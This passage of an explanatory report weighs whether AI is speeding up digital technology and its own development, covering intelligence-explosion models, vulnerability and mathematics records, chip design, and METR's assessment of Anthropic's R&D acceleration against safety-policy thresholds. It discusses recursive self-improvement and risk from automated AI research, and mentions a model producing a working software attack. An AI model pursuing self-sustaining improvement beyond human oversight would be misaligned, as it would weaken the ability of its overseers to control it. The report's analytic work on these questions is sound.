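| Training computer vision systems | 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Transistor density, calculated from Bloom and colleagues | About 5 |
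| Price-performance of graphics processors, the main AI chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |
| Price-performance of computing hardware in general | About 7 |

The chess programs and puzzle solvers behind some of these figures did not use deep learning, so they may be poor guides to modern AI. The hardware figures are probably too high, because they include savings that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. Chip companies also spent much of their growing research budgets on costlier experiments, and adding AI researchers would not by itself make those experiments cheaper.

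### Forethought's model of an intelligence explosion

Davidson and Houlden wanted to know what would happen if AI took over all the work of AI research while the supply of compute stayed fixed. They started from Epoch's figure of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it:

1. More efficient training also allows a company to build a more capable AI, so they doubled r to 2.8.
2. Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, raised it to about 4.
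3. Researchers would no longer have a growing supply of compute for experiments, which lowered it to about 3.
4. They would also lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, which lowered it to 1.7.
5. Ideas would get harder to find as software approached its limits, which lowered it to 1.2.

The estimated range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, wide enough to include both a rapid explosion and an early slowdown. Most of the adjustments are judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. Without the increase in the second step, the calculation would give an r of about 0.8, and progress would slow from the start.

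Davidson and Houlden also assume that labour accounts for half of software progress and experimental compute for the other half, which halves the effect of extra labour. Their middle estimates are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. Halving λ gives an r of 0.3 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2, and each doubling takes about 0.97 times as long as the last. They say they know of no good evidence for the value of λ.

Davidson and Houlden's forecast is dramatic mostly because they assume that full automation would immediately speed up software progress by 2 to 32 times, with a middle value of 8. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software had been doubling every three months, so at the middle value the first doubling would take about 11 days. In their estimate, progress would stop once software had become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient, but they call this limit "a massive remaining uncertainty".

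They then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of them, AI made at least as much progress in one year as it would in three years at its recent pace. In about 20%, it made at least ten years' worth. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers. It is more useful for showing what the outcome depends on.

Fast progress is possible even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and r was 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before slowing further. They leave out duplicated work among researchers, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

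### The economics of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of them explain that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others use it only if AI improves itself without human help, or only if progress is faster than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stay the same.

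The answer depends on three quantities, which the authors multiply together. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates.

The return to research measures how much algorithms improve when research effort increases. The paper sets it at 1 because the efficiency of algorithms had been roughly tripling each year, as had the number of researchers and the compute for experiments.

The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. Capability here means a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests.

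The third quantity is the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides. There is almost no direct evidence for it, so the paper calculates how large it would have to be for progress to accelerate. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least about 15% (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

They compared this threshold with experience at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. In a survey Anthropic reported in April 2026, its staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The authors think even 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

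The calculation suggests that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but both figures it compares are uncertain. The 9% is an average, and the most recent points were probably worth more than the early ones. As for the threshold, the paper cites another estimate in which the efficiency of AI algorithms, including those used after the main training, improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. With the paper's formula, that rate would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, reversing the conclusion. How much AI was already speeding up work at the laboratories is a separate question, which can be studied more directly through surveys and experiments.

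There is also some evidence that AI researchers run out of good ideas sooner than people do. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results came from a single run on one narrow task, but they give some reason to doubt that a thousand AI researchers would be as useful as a thousand human ones.

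For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, eight AI experts and ten forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about what AI would be able to do, though with so few participants the numbers are only a rough guide.

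### From better AI to other technologies

Faster progress in AI would not automatically spread to other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve AI algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making a program run faster, without getting much better at work that is harder to judge. In that case, progress would speed up in AI laboratories but hardly at all in chip factories or at network operators.

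Even within AI research, progress could come in spurts. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each of which uses half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one stage by a factor of a thousand but cannot improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the remaining stage.

A technology outside AI may also get only a temporary boost, because improving it may not let a company run more AI researchers, as improving AI software does. Better network software, for example, mostly does not. Suppose that AI gives a network company ten times as much research labour and then adds no more. If λ is 0.6, progress becomes about four times as fast. If β is 0.5, it slows to its original rate once the technology is about 16 times better. This large gain would support the driver claim, but it is not an explosion. Chips are more promising because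 better chips also provide more compute to run AI researchers.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds another source of growth, which is that a richer economy can pay for more research. It also accounts for progress in one field helping another. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. As in the worked example, infinite growth means that the equations no longer describe a real economy. Still, the simulation shows that growth might accelerate before AI takes over every field.

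In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research would speed up an economic transformation but might not cause one by itself. Automating all production, so that machines could build more machines, would raise growth dramatically under a much wider range of assumptions. For digital technology, this means AGI might need to run factories as well as design chips.

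### Assumptions behind the argument

The argument for acceleration assumes that AI can do all research work. If people still have to choose the experiments or approve the results, L cannot grow in proportion to A, however many copies of the AI are running. AGI could, by definition, do most of this work, but current systems may not be able to.

It also assumes that λ and β stay roughly constant. Past values come from human researchers, who differ in training and outlook. A thousand copies of one AI might all have the same blind spots, which would lower λ, but they could also share results instantly, which would raise it. β is likely to rise as a technology approaches its physical limits, and nobody knows how close those limits are.

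Other inputs to research must also keep up. More researchers may help little without more compute, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got conflicting results when they estimated how far researchers and compute can replace each other. Chip research also needs factories and materials, so it depends more than software research does on other inputs keeping up.

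Finally, research done by AI has to be affordable, and companies have to be free to use it. An AGI that cost more to run than a human engineer would add little to L, even if it could do everything the engineer does.

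## Which digital technologies is AI already speeding up?

If AI is adding useful labour to a technology, that technology should start to improve faster. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for this acceleration in public records, such as lists of security holes and the best times in programming contests. They plotted how quickly discoveries accumulated and checked whether the slope changed around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. They counted any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of an existing algorithm.

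The method counts every result, so it doesn't need to settle whether a person or an AI deserves the credit. But anything else that changed in early 2026 could also have changed the slope. METR published the study in *Notes*, its series for rough research, and AI agents collected and analysed all the data. METR's staff audited the results but expect some mistakes remain.

They found a sharp acceleration in security vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics and no clear change in optimisation, which means making programs faster or more efficient. The AI behind these figures falls short of most definitions of AGI, so the lack of a clear change in optimisation does not refute the claim that AGI would drive digital technology. The sharp acceleration in security vulnerabilities suggests that AI can drive a technology before it matches people at everything.

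### Security vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can use to break into a program. Software companies and security organisations give each reported vulnerability a public ID, so they are easy to count. The fourth column below shows METR's 2026 count scaled up to a full year.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
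| cURL, which transfers data over the internet | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft's products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

By early August 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all kinds of software, had as many entries for that year as for all of 2025.

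AI accounts for most of the increase at cURL and OpenSSL, but faults credited to AI make up very little of the increase at Microsoft. Either most of Microsoft's AI use goes unrecorded or something else raised the number. Microsoft told customers in July to expect more security updates because AI was helping defenders find more faults. METR also suggests that fear of AI may have led companies to spend more on traditional searches for faults.

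Many of the newly found faults are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 faults credited to AI had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across the sources that rate severity, the number of serious faults also grew, though generally more slowly than the number of minor ones.

Attackers have not yet made much use of the extra faults. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more reported vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. Perhaps most of the new vulnerabilities are of little use to criminals, or developers fixed them in time. The attacks may also come later, since attackers often exploit a vulnerability months or years after its disclosure.

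Finding software vulnerabilities used to take rare expertise. According to Anthropic, engineers with no formal security training asked its model Mythos Preview to look for them overnight, and by morning it had produced a complete, working attack.

### Mathematics

Encryption and algorithms depend on mathematics. METR counted solutions to problems on well-known lists of open problems. Mathematicians drew up most of these lists before AI could help, so they could not have chosen those problems to suit it. Three solutions in 2026 involved AI. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is on a list by Stephen Smale. The other two settled one problem and half of another on a list of 100 by Ben Green.

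METR calls this weak evidence, and a rough calculation supports this. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems from 2019 to 2025, just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 they had solved three more, wholly or partly, including the two that involved AI. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 1.2 in that time, and the probability of three or more would be about one in nine.

A much longer list, of problems posed by Paul Erdős, seems to show a clearer acceleration. However, METR had to guess when people solved many of them, and it cannot explain why the rate had already risen in 2024.

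The best-known Erdős result of the year concerns a question he posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat it by much. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, which is small but enough to refute the conjecture. The model used a method from algebraic number theory, which surprised specialists in both that field and geometry. OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics.

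The results since August are far stronger. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified the proof with several checking programs.

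Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, chosen in 2000. People had solved one of the seven in the 26 years before METR's study, and AI helped solve two more within four months after the study. METR's finding that mathematics had accelerated only somewhat is therefore out of date.

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are identical except that half the terms in the determinant have minus signs. Computers can find the determinant of an n × n table with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of n. The conjecture is that no method can do the same for the permanent. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking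 wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic showed the permanent needs at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) operations, and OpenAI showed it needs at least exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)). Both bounds grow faster than any power of n, though far more slowly than the number of operations in the best known method, which is about 2^n.

These extraordinary results have had little direct effect on technology so far. VP ≠ VNP rules out a fast algorithm instead of supplying one. Researchers have long seen it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, which says that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. Varun Kanade, a computer scientist at Oxford, thinks P versus NP will still need new methods (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*). The Riemann proof is hard to learn from. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he described it as an "unreadable travesty of slop"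 (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Cryptography

AI-driven mathematics is already changing engineering plans in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. These weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

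Engineers designed those standards to withstand quantum computers, and organisations had expected to take years to adopt them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and the US government wants everyone to hurry. AI sped up the switch by giving people an urgent reason to abandon the old technology, though it did not invent the replacement.

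The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. If METR had included cryptography in its August study, it would have found no evidence of this work, even though the work may already have been under way.

### Optimisation

METR followed seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms.

| Effort | Recent progress | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 points of playing strength a year, with no sign of acceleration | One patch, which made it 0.6% faster |
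| Gurobi, software for planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the yearly releases from 2022 to 2025 | None credited |
| MIPLIB, a public library of hard planning problems | Busiest in late 2019 and early 2020 | None credited |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent lowered from 2.3737 in 2010 to 2.371339 in 2024 | None |
| The NanoGPT training race | Regular records since September 2025 | Five contributions, a fairly small share of the total |
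| CIFAR-10, a race to train an image classifier | Record of 2.59 seconds cut by about 23% | Set the latest recognised record |
| Hutter Prize, for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 | None credited |

The exponent for matrix multiplication measures how the number of operations grows with the size of the tables. The school method has an exponent of 3, so doubling the size of the tables takes eight times as many operations. With an exponent of 2.3713, it takes about 5.2 times as many. Mathematicians achieved most of this reduction in the exponent between 1969 and 1990, and all of it without AI.

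A change in 2026 could hardly have shown up in several of these efforts. Gurobi's figures stop in 2025. Mathematicians have improved the matrix multiplication exponent only six times since 2010, so a few months without progress are normal. Stockfish's progress stayed steady, and this is better evidence because a third party tests each new version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine.

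METR itself finds the result puzzling. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple AI system had beaten the best previous results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. If AI can do this so cheaply, one would expect public records to be broken much faster.

METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent far more on using AI to find vulnerabilities than on using it to improve algorithms. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free use of Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery, because of its training or the nature of the problems. Companies may keep their best results secret. Finally, records may be patchier in some fields than in others, which tends to hide a change of pace.

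Secrecy probably matters most for algorithms that train or run AI, because a better one gives a company an advantage over its rivals. AI companies have announced several such improvements to their own systems, and Anthropic has limited customers' use of its Fable 5 model for developing advanced LLMs. But secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish, a free chess program whose contributors have little reason to hide their work.

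### Software

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how AI affects ordinary programming. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

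The tools have improved much since then. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers had withheld tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and AI may well have helped most on those tasks.

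Faster coding does not automatically produce better software. In March 2026 METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but published releases by far less. AI companies report much bigger gains among their own programmers, which are relevant to whether AI is speeding up its own development.

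AI has dramatically changed decompilation, the reconstruction of source code from a finished program. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine, losing the names and comments that made it readable. Teams of volunteers used to spend years decompiling a single video game. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI, as 404 Media reported, and decomp.dev, a website for the hobby, announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. An AI agent can compile its reconstruction and compare the result with the original program, so it can detect mistakes immediately.

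### Chips

The clearest evidence of AI supplying ideas for chips comes from OpenAI, whose engineers began using GPT-4o in early 2025 to help design Jalapeño, the company's first chip for running AI models. 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) reports that one redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less space and finished its work in one clock cycle instead of two. Overall, OpenAI estimates that AI's proposed changes shrank the chip's vector units by about 13% and its matrix units by about 10%. Tests on the manufactured chip confirmed the improvements. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI developed Jalapeño in half the usual time.

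OpenAI then applied the same approach to chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors. In November 2026 it reported gains of up to 14% in a combined measure of power, performance and area. The models rewrote the code describing circuits that AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. OpenAI says they made about a year of normal design progress in under five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip that it recently sent for manufacture. Because this is a real risk for AMD, it makes the gains more credible than OpenAI's estimates alone would.

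The 14% gain in the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, is the best result for certain blocks of the GPU, though the headline suggests it applies to the whole chip. Gains were below 10% for blocks of AMD's next flagship general-purpose processor. A single 14% gain would equal roughly five months of progress at the 35% a year by which transistor density used to grow, so AI would have to keep finding such gains to change the long-run pace. Alex Starr, who leads AMD's work on applying AI, is enthusiastic but writes in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* that "we are still early".

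Such claims can be hard to judge, as an older dispute over chip design shows. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a system in *Nature*, later named AlphaChip, that learned by trial and error where to place the large blocks of a chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts, and Google used it for its own AI chips. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that commercial software and an older search technique often did better.

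Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on other chips, had given it far less compute and had stopped the training too early. These are serious objections, since the system was supposed to improve with experience. But outsiders could not settle the dispute by repeating Google's work exactly, because the original chip designs were confidential. Google still uses AlphaChip, which is good evidence that it works but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives.

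### Science as a whole

A general acceleration of research should be visible well beyond these fields. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, published in June, Brand (2026) looked for one on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. He analyzed the full text of about 70,000 papers and the titles, authors and dates of nearly all the others from the past 20 years.

Brand found little change. The number of AI papers per year had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other subjects had grown only slightly faster than before. Established researchers were named on more papers, mainly because teams had grown. When he divided the credit for each paper among its authors, their output was flat. Papers did not contain more theorems, and the share that linked to computer code rose no faster after ChatGPT appeared.

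Brand also had an AI model look for mistakes in 4,800 mathematical proofs. If researchers were using AI to check their work, the proofs should have contained fewer mistakes that an AI could catch. But the error rate seemed to rise slightly in 2025, and some of the mistakes were in simple algebra. Brand suspects that many researchers had not yet adopted the tools. He adds that their attention is limited and the best models are expensive.

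Much of Brand's evidence ends in 2025, just before the point at which METR looked for a change. METR's later figures differ in at least one subject, combinatorics, where researchers posted 377 papers in January 2026 and 743 in July. METR points out that more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand is persuasive about the years up to 2025, but his analysis cannot show whether science sped up in 2026.

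### Does cheap checking explain the pattern?

Most of the fields with large gains have fast, reliable and largely automatic ways of checking an answer. A security researcher can run an attack to see whether it works. Lean can check a proof too long for anyone to read, and a compiler can test a reconstructed game. Chip designers have software that compares a rewritten circuit with the original and estimates its size before anyone manufactures it. These checks let an AI make thousands of attempts and discard the failures without using a person's time. They also let an AI train by practising on problems and receiving a reliable score.

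The weaker results fit this explanation too. Automatic tests cannot show whether a change will make a large program harder to maintain, so a person has to read the change. The argument over AlphaChip lasted for years because outsiders could not run the decisive comparison.

Ease of checking cannot fully explain which technologies AI is speeding up, because optimisation work is also easy to check. A computer can time a training run or measure a compressed file without human judgement, yet METR found no clear acceleration in these fields. Some of these checks are also less decisive than they look. The chess engine Stockfish gains about 50 Elo points a year through many small changes, and even 20,000 games leave a typical error of a point or two, so it takes a lot of computing to tell whether a small change helped.

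The supply of easy targets probably matters more. Every new vulnerability adds to the count, however minor, and there is an enormous amount of software that no expert has searched carefully. Many of the hundreds of problems Erdős left had also received little attention. A new Stockfish patch, by contrast, has to improve on everything that skilled people have tried over more than a decade. AI may therefore be as good at optimisation as it is at finding security holes and still produce fewer results. If easy targets do matter more, AI should find fewer new vulnerabilities once it has worked through the backlog of old code.

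The autumn proofs complicate this account because the Riemann hypothesis was not a neglected problem. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. AI can therefore make progress on some problems that experts have studied heavily, at least when a computer can verify every step.

METR's data are less useful for judging whether AI can do as well where results are not easy to verify. METR notes that researchers can usually reduce progress to a single number only in fields where results are easy to verify, so nearly all the fields its study compares are of this kind. The study leaves out work such as designing a reliable network or deciding which product to build.

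## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The strong form of the claim that AGI drives digital technology is that progress will keep accelerating. This depends on whether AI can improve AI, because better AI software adds to the research labour that produced it. Without that feedback, AGI could still help chip designers and programmers, but the boost would fade.

Until recently, much of the evidence came from surveys that asked employees how productive AI made them. In May, METR (2026) criticised one such survey while reviewing Anthropic's argument that Claude was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Later that year, Anthropic let METR look at its internal records.

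### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

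METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

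That interval leaves out the uncertainty about how to analyse the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

Unreleased models make a large difference to the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. The result surprised some specialists. Ryan Greenblatt, who models AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

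In METR's rough judgement, AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

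Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz thinks the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence does. He may well be right, but readers cannot verify this.

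Whether the factor is just above or just below 2 matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which counts AI progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In a document released in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the claim was less certain in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

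### Other explanations for the acceleration

AI progress had already sped up before agents could do much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models. These are LLMs that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of progress showed an acceleration, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. The fourth, which gives a model five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, did not show an acceleration.

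*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts that began in 2024, argues that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, but later. The acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had doubled progress on top of the gain from reasoning models, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company appears to have sped up only once.

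This objection is strong because it explains both accelerations with a single cause. If Anthropic only caught up with OpenAI's training methods, its scores should keep rising at a steady rate, whereas a feedback loop should make them rise faster and faster. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to distinguish between the two explanations.

The size of Mythos may also explain part of the gain. In the spring, Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can make such a jump early, but it can't keep increasing model size at that rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and still needed a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards to fit the data. On this reading, the acceleration is real but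 smaller than METR's main estimate.

### How much research is AI doing?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study of Anthropic.

1. AI improves through better algorithms and more training compute. Researchers mainly speed up the algorithms, so algorithms must speed up by more than the total. If both had contributed equally, for example, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
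2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the required increase is perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold increase in this sense is much better than hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in each other's way. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes in the outside world.

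Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. But her range is wide, and METR's trial with programmers in early 2025 showed that such reports can be badly wrong.

Cotra's second step holds the compute for experiments at its usual rate of growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that Anthropic did so. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt:

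software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the extra progress. Applying that share to METR's 80% would give AI labour 44% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli also puts it below half. METR's finding about training compute does not settle AI labour's share, because experiments also use compute. AI would still be the reason for buying that compute, but a feedback loop that needs ever more purchased chips is weaker than one that needs only better software.

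### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its own staff use AI. It released *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a second report with the same main title in November.

In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June the company's agents had worked less than the humans in its research organisation, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour there. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices.

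Agents had also taken over some routine help. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and fewer came to several teams' office hours. One team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. High-level planning was still only a minimal share of what agents wrote.

More activity does not necessarily mean more progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much research. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more compute than in 2025.

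Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates differ greatly by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

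OpenAI explained in September that it had used an AI classifier to estimate whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need for each task. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could make agents look better than they are if they do worse on work that is hard to check. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

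Success rates can change when researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose half the tasks are monitoring runs and half are writing code to run finished models. At the reported rates, agents would succeed at 52% of them. If three-quarters were monitoring instead, they would succeed at about 66% with no improvement in the AI. OpenAI did report a notable increase in agents' monitoring work between January and August. The rates can also understate progress, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder problems that take the same length of time.

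The doubling from 23% to 46% is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to OpenAI's researchers, but it does not measure exactly how much more capable the agents became. To measure that, evaluators need to give every model the same tasks.

### Time horizons and real work

METR uses time horizons to measure AI progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would make them ten times as long in a year. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reading of METR's data from October, gives a slower doubling time of 129 days, or about a sevenfold increase in a year. Kinniment and colleagues found weaker results on tasks that need judgement.

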